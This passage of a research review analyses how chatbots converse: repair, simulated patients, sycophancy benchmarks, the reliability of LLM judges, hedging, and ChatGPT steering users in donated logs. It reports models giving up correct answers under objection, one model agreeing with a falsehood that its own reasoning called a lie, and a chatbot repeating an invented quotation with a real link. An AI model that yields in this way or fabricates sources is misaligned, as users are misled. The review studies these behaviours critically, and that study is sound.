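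Conversation analysts gave a customer's opening explanation to a bank's chatbot and to an OpenAI model. The bank's chatbot did not understand it, but the OpenAI model did. The model greeted the customer, sympathized about websites, gave several reassurances ("You can put the computer away, rest your eyes") and offered to handle the technical work. It ended by asking where and when the customer wanted to go.

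The salesperson's laugh acknowledged the customer's embarrassment and let her say what she wanted in her own words. After the model's reply, she would have been expected to give a destination and dates. The model had correctly predicted that she wanted to book a holiday. A customer calling to cancel one would have had to correct that prediction first, much like the patient whose doctor sums up the visit as being about headaches.

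The comparison rests on a single example and is not quite fair to the model, because a laugh on the phone takes a second, while a typed reply that only said "go on" would require another message from the user. Asking for the destination and dates at once may save time. The analysts do not claim that people converse better, and they also print a long-winded call to a window company and a cold call in which the salesperson makes hasty assumptions.

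Waring (2026), in *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern in spoken conversations. English learners made 30 recordings with ChatGPT and 30 with proficient English speakers. All began from the same instruction to act as a classmate meeting the learner on Monday after the weekend. ChatGPT typically praised what the learner had said, gave a reason for the praise and asked for more. When a learner mentioned preparing for a job interview, it said that this sounded exciting and that preparing could be intense but rewarding, then asked three questions in a row. The human partners varied their responses more and sometimes said only "mm hm" or "oh yes".

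Waring calls ChatGPT a perpetual cheerleader and a perpetual expert. It rarely treated anything a learner said as news. When one learner said she hadn't known much about Michael Jackson's childhood before seeing a musical about him, ChatGPT told her how his childhood had shaped his music. It also hardly ever started a repair. When another learner said he had seen the opera *Moby Dick*, ChatGPT was silent for three seconds and then praised *La Bohème*. By contrast, a human partner who missed a learner's remark about the town of Stamford asked, "what was that?"

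This constantly knowing stance fits Lange's worry that AI systems lack self-doubt, but Waring's recordings do not show whether it made the learners trust ChatGPT more. The learners often directed the conversation themselves by introducing topics, asking ChatGPT to correct their English and telling it to repeat itself, which they would seldom get to do in a classroom.

The repetition also appears in typed chats with older models. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compares 322 emotional-support chats with 50 conversations between people. Models reused a supportive tactic from one turn to the next about twice as often as human supporters did.

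### Three simulated patients

Professionals also use chatbots to practise their own side of institutional talk. In one study, a physiotherapist at an Australian hospital interviewed three simulated patients by voice. GPT-4o played all three as 45-year-old women with neck pain, the first Chinese, the second Australian and the third Indian. The physiotherapist, whom the researchers call Lisa, had moved to Australia from China three years earlier. The researchers wanted to know how she would respond to cultural stereotypes in the model's answers.

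The Chinese patient said her parents lived with her and helped her. A physiotherapist would normally ask more about such help, but Lisa said "okay" and turned to the subject of the patient's living space. Lisa explained afterwards that she had heard a stereotype and chosen not to pursue it.

The Australian patient had a supportive partner and spent weekends gardening and having barbecues with friends. Lisa called this "sweet" and used it in her advice about pain. But in the interview afterwards, she criticised this description too, because the Australians she knew had more varied lives.

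The Indian patient was a housewife who cooked, cleaned and lifted heavy things. Lisa connected the neck pain to this work, and later herself suggested that the housework was why the patient wanted to recover quickly. She told the researchers she didn't know whether the portrayal was a stereotype; the only Indian patient she had treated was a man.

The recordings do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the stereotypes became entrenched in Lisa's thinking as she talked. Nobody measured her beliefs before and after the exercise. When a patient says she does heavy housework, a physiotherapist should ask how the pain affects it, whatever the physiotherapist believes about Indian women in general. Lisa also saw the patients in a fixed order, so she may have become more forthcoming because she was getting used to the exercise.

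The interviews are the most useful part of the study because they show how little a transcript may reveal about what a speaker believes. When Lisa said "okay" to the Chinese patient, she had decided not to engage, although her reply looks like ordinary acceptance. She responded warmly to the Australian patient but had doubts she did not voice.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT why it had given the patients these traits. They treated its answer, that living with extended family reflected Chinese values, as evidence of its reasoning. Erdal's work gives a reason to be cautious about such explanations.

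### Errors that nobody notices

Erdal's 24 chats cannot show how often users challenge a chatbot, because his searches were not meant to find every case. They also cannot show how often a chatbot apologises when challenged, because he found 19 of them by searching for apologies. Chats in which the chatbot did not concede, or conceded without using the word "apologise", were much less likely to be included.

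Erdal also selected users who persisted. The person who asked about Nancy B. had already asked in an earlier chat, where the chatbot said the case was about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got the same story and left without objecting. They began the second chat 29 seconds later. On its own, the first chat would not have met Erdal's criteria, although the user had almost certainly noticed the error.

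Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting chats whether or not anything went wrong in them. In *An exploratory study on agency negotiations in student–chatbot conversations*, Einarsson and Pashevich (2026) analysed 503 chats donated by eight Danish university students. They identified conversational patterns in three main types of activity and asked how the students and the chatbot negotiated agency, or the capacity to shape what happens.

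Einarsson and Pashevich divide agency into signification, domination and legitimation, terms familiar from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Roughly, these concern what things mean, who controls the work and what conduct is acceptable. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to plan an essay. If the student explains what the teacher means by "argument", that concerns signification. If the student says "Just give me the headings", that is an attempt to control the work, which concerns domination. If the student asks whether using the plan would be cheating, that concerns legitimation. Einarsson and Pashevich argue that human–machine relations are "recursively shaped in dialogue", meaning that each exchange affects the terms of the next.

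This approach can capture routine use that a search for errors would miss and follow the same person across many chats. But eight volunteers cannot represent students in general, and donors may leave out chats that embarrass them. Einarsson and Pashevich acknowledge the limits of their sample and call the study exploratory.

Collections of ordinary chats also show that users often ask for changes when nothing is factually wrong. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examines 21 chats from various kinds of work. Users corrected facts but also refined the style and reframed their requests. The paper treats these changes as a normal part of working with a chatbot. A user who writes "make it shorter" is directing the work, not necessarily disputing what the assistant knows.

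Even a complete record of someone's chats would not show which errors they failed to notice. Most users in Erdal's close analyses either knew the answer already or could see at once that a link was dead. One user, though, had to read the source to find the error. They had asked for passages in ancient Greek texts about laurels for Olympic athletes, and the chatbot quoted lines from the travel writer Pausanias with a working link. The user opened it and found a description of temple sculptures instead. The chatbot apologised, gave the same link again and quoted more of the invented passage. If the user had not opened the link, the transcript would have shown a request for a source and what looked like a helpful answer.

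The next speaker's response, CA's usual evidence, does not reveal errors that the user fails to notice. A student who knew nothing about Nancy B. might have thanked the chatbot for the sterilisation story and put it in an essay. The thanks would show that the student had accepted the answer, but not that it was false. Unnoticed errors are also the most likely to change what someone believes. To study them, a researcher would have to choose chats regardless of how the user reacted and check the assistant's claims against other sources.

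## Controlled tests of how assistants assert, defend and give up claims

Researchers can avoid depending on what users notice by writing the user's side of the chat themselves. They choose questions whose answers they know, give many models the same objection and count how often each one gives up a correct answer. These tests measure how models respond to an objection, but because no real person wants the answer, they cannot show why people object or what people make of the reply.

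### Flip-or-hold tests

Early tests recorded only whether the model changed its answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged each answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The rate of change depended on the wording of the challenge. It was 27 per cent after "Are you sure?" and 57 per cent after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

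Laban and colleagues also counted how often the ten models, all now obsolete, apologised, and found that apologies were a poor predictor of changed answers. Claude 2 changed 57 per cent of its answers but apologised in only 14 per cent of conversations, while Cohere's Command changed 15 per cent and apologised in 43 per cent.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a later benchmark that lengthened the argument to five turns. The benchmark records the turn at which a model first gives way and how many times it switches sides.

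Changing an answer is a mistake only if the answer was right, so Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both how often models gave up right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones after the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions were multiple choice. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, or a few sentences, Qwen3-4B gave up 8 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12 per cent of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 14 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43 per cent of its wrong ones.

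Whether objecting helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Qwen3-4B first answered 66 of every 100 questions correctly. With long replies, the objection led it to give up 13.6 per cent of those 66 answers, or about 9, and correct 43.2 per cent of the other 34, or about 15. By Lee's break-even rule, the objection helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. For Qwen3-4B that threshold is 43.2/56.8, or 76 per cent. Laban and colleagues capped replies at 200 tokens, so their test may have missed some corrections that longer replies would have produced.

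Vague objections look less useful in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), which tested objecting separately from supplying an answer. On 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after the user asked a second time, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also led models to abandon many correct ones. Tran's results probably differ from Lee's because the questions and the length of the replies were different. A model can work out some multiple-choice problems if it has enough space, but writing more will not produce a name it never learned.

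Much of the tendency to give up correct answers when challenged seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after that training. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the earlier versions mostly gave up no more than 20 per cent of their correct answers. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their highest-confidence ones.

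### Six objections and four layers

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used ideas from conversation analysis to record more than whether an answer changed. The researchers prepared 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third ask for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each conversation has four turns: the question, the model's answer, a scripted objection and the model's reply. The researchers analysed only that last reply.

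They wrote six kinds of objection, each aimed at a different weakness in the answer:

| Objection | What it disputes | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for the claim | "That's baseless." | All |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All |
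| Established knowledge | Whether the field agrees | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
| Role | The right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is safe | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

Every objection has a mild, a medium and a strong version. "I don't think that's quite right" is the mild form of "That's completely false." There are three kinds of objection for fact questions, three for explanations and five for advice. With 70 questions of each type and three strengths, that makes 2,310 scenarios, and 14 models produced 32,340 replies. Advice accounts for 45 per cent of the replies, so it affects the overall averages more than either other type does.

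The role objection disputes the right to tell someone what to do, which Stevanovic and Peräkylä would call deontic authority. Alnasser and colleagues count it under epistemic authority, which they define as a claim to knowledge, competence or the right to advise. Their definition is broader than Heritage's.

They then labelled each reply on four layers:

| Layer | Possible labels | Example from the replies |
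|---|---|---|
| Claim | Maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced | Modified: the Berlin Wall "did not exactly 'fall'" but opened in November 1989 |
| Authority | Stays with the model, goes to an outside expert or source, or goes to the user | Outside expert: "Please consult with a healthcare professional." |
| Social handling | Validates the user, stays neutral or resists | Resists: "I made no mistake." |
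| Evidence | Bare assertion, reasoning, general appeal to authority or named source | Named source: Article II of the US Constitution, on how long a president serves |

The layers can conflict within one reply. After a model said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the user objected that this didn't seem correct. The model replied, "You are right!", repeated that the wall fell in 1989 and apologised "for the error". A flip-or-hold test would record only that the model held its answer. Alnasser and colleagues record that it kept the claim and its own authority, validated the user, apologised and gave no evidence.

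### Keeping the claim while giving way politely

Models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies. They softened it in 18 per cent, abandoned it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5 per cent. Replacement may be rare because the scripted users never suggested another answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that every model tested gave in more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer.

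Models were usually right to keep their claims on fact questions. Two other language models checked all 980 first answers to these questions and rated about 96 per cent correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with this. The fact questions are therefore a good test of whether a model gives in to objections, but they reveal little about stubbornness, because a model that ignored every objection would have scored almost perfectly. By Lee's rule, an objection could improve accuracy here only if the model corrected wrong answers at more than 24 times the rate at which it gave up right ones.

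Models validated the user in 85 per cent of replies and openly resisted in 2 per cent. Much of what Alnasser and colleagues call "conflicting behaviour", in which a model validates the user without changing its own claims, is ordinary politeness. One such reply begins "I understand your skepticism" and then cites the Constitution to show that the user is mistaken. Ben did much the same when he told Ana that she used to be right about the pharmacy.

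Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, also argue that a test should not treat acknowledging a user's feelings as giving way. In their example, a user's peers have humiliated them for believing that the earth is flat. The assistant should sympathise about the humiliation but still say that the earth is round. They score acknowledging feelings and giving way separately in ten-turn chats. Some of the eight models they tested gave way under sustained pressure, and models instructed to put accuracy first tended to become cold and dismissive.

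Apologies are harder to explain as mere politeness, because apologising for an error implies that there was one. Models apologised in 33 per cent of replies, and in 59 per cent of those, or nearly one in five replies overall, they kept the original claim.

An apology was a weak sign that a model had changed its claim. Models kept their claim in 58.7 per cent of replies with an apology and 68.1 per cent of replies without one. Alnasser and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.66, which means that the odds of keeping the claim were about a third lower when the model apologised. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Apologies rose from 23 per cent after mild objections to 42 per cent after strong ones, without a matching rise in changed claims.

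The labels do not capture a difference that matters to a conversation analyst. One model responded to an objection about oxygen's atomic number with "I apologize if there was a misunderstanding" and repeated its answer. This reply received the same labels as the one about the Berlin Wall. But in the oxygen reply the model admits no error and is consistent, whereas in the Berlin Wall reply it tells the user that they are right and then contradicts them. The share of apologies that misled anyone is therefore smaller than 59 per cent, but the published figures do not show by how much.

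Lee found a similar split in the model OLMo-2 7B. It opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it gave up only 20 per cent of its correct answers. The Qwen3 models in the same test almost never opened this way.

### Handing authority to outside experts

The model still presented itself as the one who knows in three-quarters of replies. The published rates imply that it gave that role to an outside expert or source in about 15 per cent and to the user in about 10 per cent.

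Models referred the user to outside experts in 28 per cent of replies about advice, compared with 6 per cent for facts and 3 per cent for explanations. The rate was 57 per cent for health advice, 49 per cent for legal advice and 33 per cent for financial advice. It was below 15 per cent in politics and religion, where the stakes can be just as high but no single profession has the answers.

The objections may explain part of this gap, because only advice questions drew "You're not qualified" and "That advice could cause real harm." It is also unclear how much the objections changed the replies, because the researchers labelled only the last one. A model that always adds "see a doctor" therefore looks the same as one that adds it only under pressure.

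Handing over authority can improve an answer. A user with migraines three or four times a week asked what to take, and a model suggested common painkillers such as ibuprofen. When told that this could cause real harm, it replied that migraines this frequent are a "clear medical red flag" and need a professional evaluation. This was better advice because taking painkillers so often can itself cause headaches. Another reply to the same question said only that an AI language model is not authorised to give medical advice. Both replies count as abandoning the claim and deferring to an expert, but only the "red flag" reply gives the user a reason to see a doctor.

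### Differences between models

Individual models differed widely from the averages. Grok 4.1 and the two Qwen models kept their claims in at least 90 per cent of replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, kept theirs in roughly 35 to 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did so in 40 per cent. Larger and newer models were not consistently firmer than small ones.

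These habits also partly explain how often an apology came with a changed claim. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its claim when it apologised, while Qwen 2.5 72B kept its claim after more than 85 per cent of its apologies. But across all replies, Haiku changed its claim most of the time and Qwen hardly ever did. A user would therefore learn more about whether the claim had changed from knowing which model replied than from the apology.

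Grok 4.1 named a source in about 62 per cent of replies, compared with an average of 12 per cent. The label records only whether a reply names a source. None of the models could search the web during the test, and a model can name a source that does not support its claim, as happened when the lawyer asked ChatGPT about invented court decisions.

Some comparisons between objections are misleading because the objections apply to different kinds of claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often after a factual correction than on average, but factual corrections occur only with fact questions, while the average also includes advice. The difference may arise because Sonnet keeps factual claims more often than recommendations, rather than because a user told it that it was wrong.

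Models from Chinese developers kept 76 per cent of their claims, compared with 58 per cent for models from American developers. The Chinese group contains only four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which abandoned 2 per cent of its claims, and the DeepSeek model, which abandoned 40 per cent. Alnasser and colleagues rightly do not attribute the difference between the two groups to culture.

Several of the 14 models have successors. Claude Sonnet 5 followed Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 followed V3.2. Developers have since released even newer models. The five small models date from 2023 and 2024. The percentages therefore describe particular models at one time and are a poor basis for choosing an assistant now.

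### Can a language model label the replies?

Alnasser and colleagues had 32,340 replies to label on four layers, too many for people to label practically, so they used Llama 3.3 70B as an LLM judge, a language model that labels transcripts in place of human coders. They gave the model the whole conversation and written definitions, and asked for one layer at a time. An expert then independently labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert labelled 100 of those.

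Counting how often two coders agree is not enough, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two coders sort 100 replies into "kept" and "gave up", and each puts 70 in "kept". They agree on 60 that kept the claim and 20 that gave it up, so their observed agreement is 80 per cent. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

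κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It can be low even when coders agree on most replies, if one label is rare. If each coder had marked only five of 100 replies as "gave up" and they had agreed on just one, their observed agreement would be 92 per cent but kappa would be only 0.16. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports kappas slightly below zero for this reason, despite high observed agreement.

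On the claim layer, the judge and the human expert agreed on 71 per cent of replies. The kappa was 0.52, which is moderate under the convention that *NormasTCU* (2026) follows (0.41 to 0.60). For comparison, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median of 0.78 across ten studies. Agreement was higher on authority (0.78), social handling (0.72) and evidence (0.67) than on claims, and was almost perfect on apologies (0.94).

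The two human experts reached only 0.54 on the claim layer, and Alnasser and colleagues conclude that the distinctions are difficult for anyone and that the judge is not especially bad at them. But another of their results is evidence against this, because the judge got most replies wrong even when they were clear enough for the two experts to agree on. The experts gave the same claim label to 69 of the 100 replies they both read, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69.

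The main difficulty was telling a maintained claim from a softened one. When the researchers merged those two labels, and merged "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67 and the judge matched the experts' shared verdict in 85 per cent of cases. The more reliable result is therefore that models kept or softened their claims in about 83 per cent of replies and dropped them in about 17 per cent. The 65 per cent figure and the finding that 59 per cent of apologies came with an unchanged claim both depend on the weakest distinction in the coding. It is safer to say that models usually apologised without dropping their claims.

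A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, produced similar overall patterns, though its kappa on the claim layer was only 0.40. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence that their judgments are correct. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), LLM judges ranked the systems consistently with one another, but their pattern differed from the human ratings.

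The tools and the models under test also overlap. Llama 3.3 70B is both the main judge and one of the 14 models tested. Alnasser and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 helped prepare the questions and did not answer them, but they also list it among the models that did.

### Longer arguments and other languages

A four-turn script ends after one objection, but a real user may keep objecting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and makes a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. In one run, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held out for 11 turns, then agreed with the user, even though its written reasoning at that point described agreeing as a lie.

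On 100 questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the falsehood in 25 per cent of runs by the fifth turn and 65 per cent by the twenty-fifth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42 to 74 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 50 to 92 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51 to 97 per cent. These figures include the runs, at most 8 per cent, in which the model failed to give the correct answer at the start. The models resisted much better when the user was pushing a stereotype, with final endorsement rates between 20 and 62 per cent.

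Fixed scripts put less pressure on a model than a simulated user does. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with prepared objections, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by the fifth turn in 20 per cent of runs, down from 50 per cent. Alnasser and colleagues' study also used scripted objections, so it probably understates how often models yield.

The 25-turn figures may overstate how often models give way, however. A run ends the first time the judge marks the model as having surrendered, so the model has no chance to recover and the total can only rise with length. The judge's errors also accumulate over a run. If it wrongly recorded a surrender in 1 per cent of turns, about 22 per cent of 25-turn runs would end with a false surrender. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a strict definition of surrender, and a human coder agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.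 Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, though some might argue that long about their health or their marriage.

Alnasser and colleagues tested only English, and how assistants disagree varies between languages. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers placed a false statement inside a request for study resources or academic papers, so the user never asked whether it was true. Seven models pushed back in 65 per cent of replies. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that pushed back only hinted at the error, with phrases such as "highly controversial".

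That study labels phrases within a reply, so it can identify replies that both push back on the false statement and affirm it, which a single label per reply would miss. The models did both in 29 per cent of all replies, usually affirming the statement first. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. A judge reading the whole reply could fairly record that the model had corrected the user, but in an accompanying experiment with 300 people, many readers still did not rate the statement as false.

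### How certain the models sound

How firmly a model holds a claim is separate from how certain it sounds, which conversation analysts call its epistemic stance. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, show why counting phrases such as "I think" fails to measure stance. They asked eight models 104 questions, phrasing each question in five ways. One phrasing asks what experts generally hold, another asks for the model's personal position, and a neutral one asks for its "take".

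They measured wording as the share of first-person phrases among all phrases that attribute a view to somebody. They measured content separately, using two LLM judges to decide whether each sentence stated the model's own position or reported facts and other people's views. With the neutral phrasing, most models used almost no first-person phrases, yet between 27 and 48 per cent of the counted sentences stated a position, so a reader looking for "I think" would have taken these answers for neutral reports.

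Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. When the question asked for the model's own view instead of the experts', its share of first-person phrases rose by 47 percentage points, but its share of sentences taking a position rose by only 9. Across the eight models, however, those with larger increases in one measure also tended to have larger increases in the other, so first-person wording is still some evidence that a model is taking a position.

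The positions themselves were unstable. Liu and Ren used a version of kappa to check whether a model took the same side under three of the phrasings, and no model scored above 0.5. But they did not compare the judges' labels with human ones or record how often the two judges disagreed. They also asked each question only once per phrasing, so some of the instability may be random variation between replies.

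In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy". Genuine markers limit the claim and point to a kind of evidence, as in the statement that "some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" memory. Performed hesitancy, such as a reflexive remark that something "remains an open question", sounds modest without telling the reader what is uncertain or why.

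Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' essays contained about 11 markers of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, compared with about 6 for each human group. They also contained 24 genuine markers per 100 sentences, fewer than the experts' 28 but more than the other writers' 18.

The instructions may explain part of the doubling. Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", whereas the human essays came from magazines and websites. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but asking models to discuss uncertainty could just as easily increase performed hesitancy. Bakhshi used a language model to apply the labels and did not check them against human coding. People might well disagree about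 whether hesitancy is genuine or performed. The texts were essays of about 1,500 words, so the result may not carry over to chat.

A hedge could still be useful if a model used it consistently. If "perhaps" always went with the claims a model was least sure of, regular users could learn to read it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the other answers contradicted that sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it.

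Different hedges went with much the same level of confidence, and the level for any one hedge varied between sets of questions. Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their hedges came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A hedged sentence from such a model is somewhat less certain than an unhedged one, but readers can learn little about which claim is safer from whether the model writes "it is likely" or "I think". The man who reported a traffic accident to the emergency services hedged more informatively, because the listener learned more about how he knew from each change in his wording.

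## Who sets the direction of a chat: donated logs and users' own accounts

ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer. After explaining the rules on rental deposits, for example, it may offer to draft a letter to the landlord. Researchers need long records of ordinary use to see who decides what a chat turns to next, because tests of how models defend their claims don't measure this. A few researchers have now collected such records.

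### Three hundred donated histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, relied on European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants requested their chat histories from OpenAI and donated them for five dollars, with small extra payments for a survey and other files. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns. (In this study a turn is a user's message together with ChatGPT's reply, which a conversation analyst would count as two.)

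Unlike WildChat's users, the participants wrote most of their messages before they had heard of the study. The histories also cover almost two years of each participant's chats on average, whereas about 95 per cent of the users in WildChat's later release have only one conversation. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, so they were heavy users. Half lived in the United States and the rest in four European countries, and nearly two-thirds were under 35. People with chats they wanted to keep private could also choose not to volunteer.

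### How the labels work

Karnam and colleagues count an attempt to steer when ChatGPT ends a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They gave GPT-4o each reply together with the user's next message. It had to decide whether the two supported the statement that the user had accepted the suggestion or supplied the information. This adapts a standard task in language processing called textual entailment, which asks whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. These invented cases show how the rule works:

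| How ChatGPT's reply ends | What the user does next | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It offers to draft a letter to the landlord | Says yes | Followed |
| It asks which city the user is travelling from | Names the city | Followed |
| It offers to draft a letter to the landlord | Asks how long they have to complain | Not followed |
| It explains the deposit rules and stops | Asks about paying in cash | No attempt |

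ChatGPT suggested a direction in 42.9 per cent of turns and made no suggestion in the other 57.1 per cent. Users followed the suggestion in 18.3 per cent of all turns and did not follow it in 24.6 per cent, so they followed about 43 per cent of ChatGPT's suggestions (18.3/42.9).

A conversation counts as followed if the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions, which happened in 30.1 per cent of conversations. In 30.2 per cent, ChatGPT made suggestions but the user took up none, and in 39.7 per cent it made no suggestions.

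GPT-4o also labelled the role users gave ChatGPT. An advisor offers expertise, an assistant carries out instructions, and a companion keeps the user company on roughly equal terms. Users took up at least one suggestion in 42.3 per cent of companion conversations, 34.4 per cent of assistant conversations and 25.3 per cent of advisor conversations. In another 55.6 per cent of advisor conversations, users received suggestions but took up none. Users who came to ChatGPT for its knowledge were thus the least likely to let it choose what came next, as one would expect if people treat authority on a subject as separate from authority to direct the conversation.

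Karnam and colleagues infer from the companion figure that people in personal or emotional conversations are more likely to follow the model. Role-play, which makes up 43 per cent of companion conversations, could also explain the figure. In a role-playing game, ChatGPT might describe a locked door and ask what the user's character does. A user who answers is continuing a game they asked for.

### What counts as being steered

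The measure counts a user's reply as successful steering even when ChatGPT needed the information to do what the user asked. For example, ChatGPT cannot recommend a train without knowing where the user is starting from, and a user who answers "Leeds" has not given up any control of the chat.

This rule also affects one of the study's more worrying results. Users disclosed personal data in about 60 per cent of the conversations in which they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which they ignored every suggestion. Part of this association comes from the definitions, because a user who answers a question about their age or symptoms counts as both following a suggestion and disclosing personal data.

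The 24.6 per cent is a poor measure of resistance because ignoring an offer counts as not following it. The technical label for this, "contradiction", makes it sound like a refusal. Between people, ignoring an offer usually seems rude, but chat users can skip one without seeming rude. They may not have read to the end of the reply, or may have had their next question ready.

The 43 per cent figure also excludes users who read an offer and then left. GPT-4o labelled the user's next message, and no message follows the last reply in a conversation. With 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns, these last replies are about one in six. If ChatGPT makes offers in them as often as elsewhere, users take up less than 43 per cent of all its offers.

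The measure covers only the end of each reply. Earlier in a reply, ChatGPT might describe only two of a tenant's five possible remedies, or tell the tenant to stop paying rent. Either could affect what the tenant does far more than a closing offer to draft a letter. The measure also has no label for steering by the user, although the user normally opens the chat and chooses the first topic.

GPT-4o's labels are also often wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 262 turns by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o matched the final labels 75 per cent of the time. The two researchers' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.83. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, chance agreement would be about 42 per cent, and that kappa would mean they agreed on about 90 per cent of turns. The task was a good deal easier for them than for GPT-4o. Karnam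 and colleagues conclude from such figures that the labelling was almost as hard for people as for the model, but this comparison is misleading because kappa corrects for chance and the accuracy figure doesn't. The 75 per cent figure also doesn't show which labels GPT-4o confused, so the true rate of uptake could be some way above or below 43 per cent.

### The rise after GPT-4o

Karnam and colleagues report that users followed at least one suggestion in about 11 per cent of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50 per cent afterwards.

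The size of this rise is uncertain. The text describes a share of conversations, but the chart it refers to shows the average share of each participant's turns. According to the same passage, conversations without any attempt remained the majority throughout. If that is right and users followed a suggestion in almost half of conversations, there would be hardly any in which they ignored every suggestion, yet these make up 30 per cent of the whole dataset. It is more certain that there was a rise, because the proportion of participants who followed a suggestion in at least one conversation also rose steadily.

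Users could have followed more suggestions because ChatGPT made more of them, without becoming any more compliant. If users always take up 43 per cent of suggestions, an increase in suggestions from 20 to 60 per cent of turns would raise the share of turns in which users follow one from about 9 to about 26 per cent.

Longer conversations have a similar effect, because one followed suggestion is enough to put a whole conversation in the "followed" group. If a user follows a suggestion in one turn out of ten, the probability that a conversation contains at least one followed suggestion is 27 per cent with three chances to follow one and 47 per cent with six. Conversations that involved steering got longer after GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering makes conversations longer, but longer conversations also give ChatGPT more chances to steer successfully.

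People were also using ChatGPT for different things. The share of conversations about programming was 52 per cent lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, and the share of role-play was nearly three times as high. A programmer who pastes in an error message may want only a fix, while a role-playing game needs a prompt for the next move.

Karnam and colleagues warn that model-initiated suggestions may reduce users' autonomy, especially when they arrive through updates that users may not notice. The concern is fair because OpenAI can change how often millions of people receive an offer without asking them. But the rise does not by itself show that anyone lost control. A user who accepts the offer of a letter they needed gets what they wanted with less typing. In the 2007 clinic trial, patients listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers could tell that the doctor's extra question served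 the patients' own aims. Donated logs contain no such list. To show a loss of autonomy, a researcher would need evidence that chats went in directions users had not wanted, or would have rejected if they had thought about it. The label "followed" covers those users as well as users who were glad of the offer and users who had asked to be told what to do.

### Being led by "Day"

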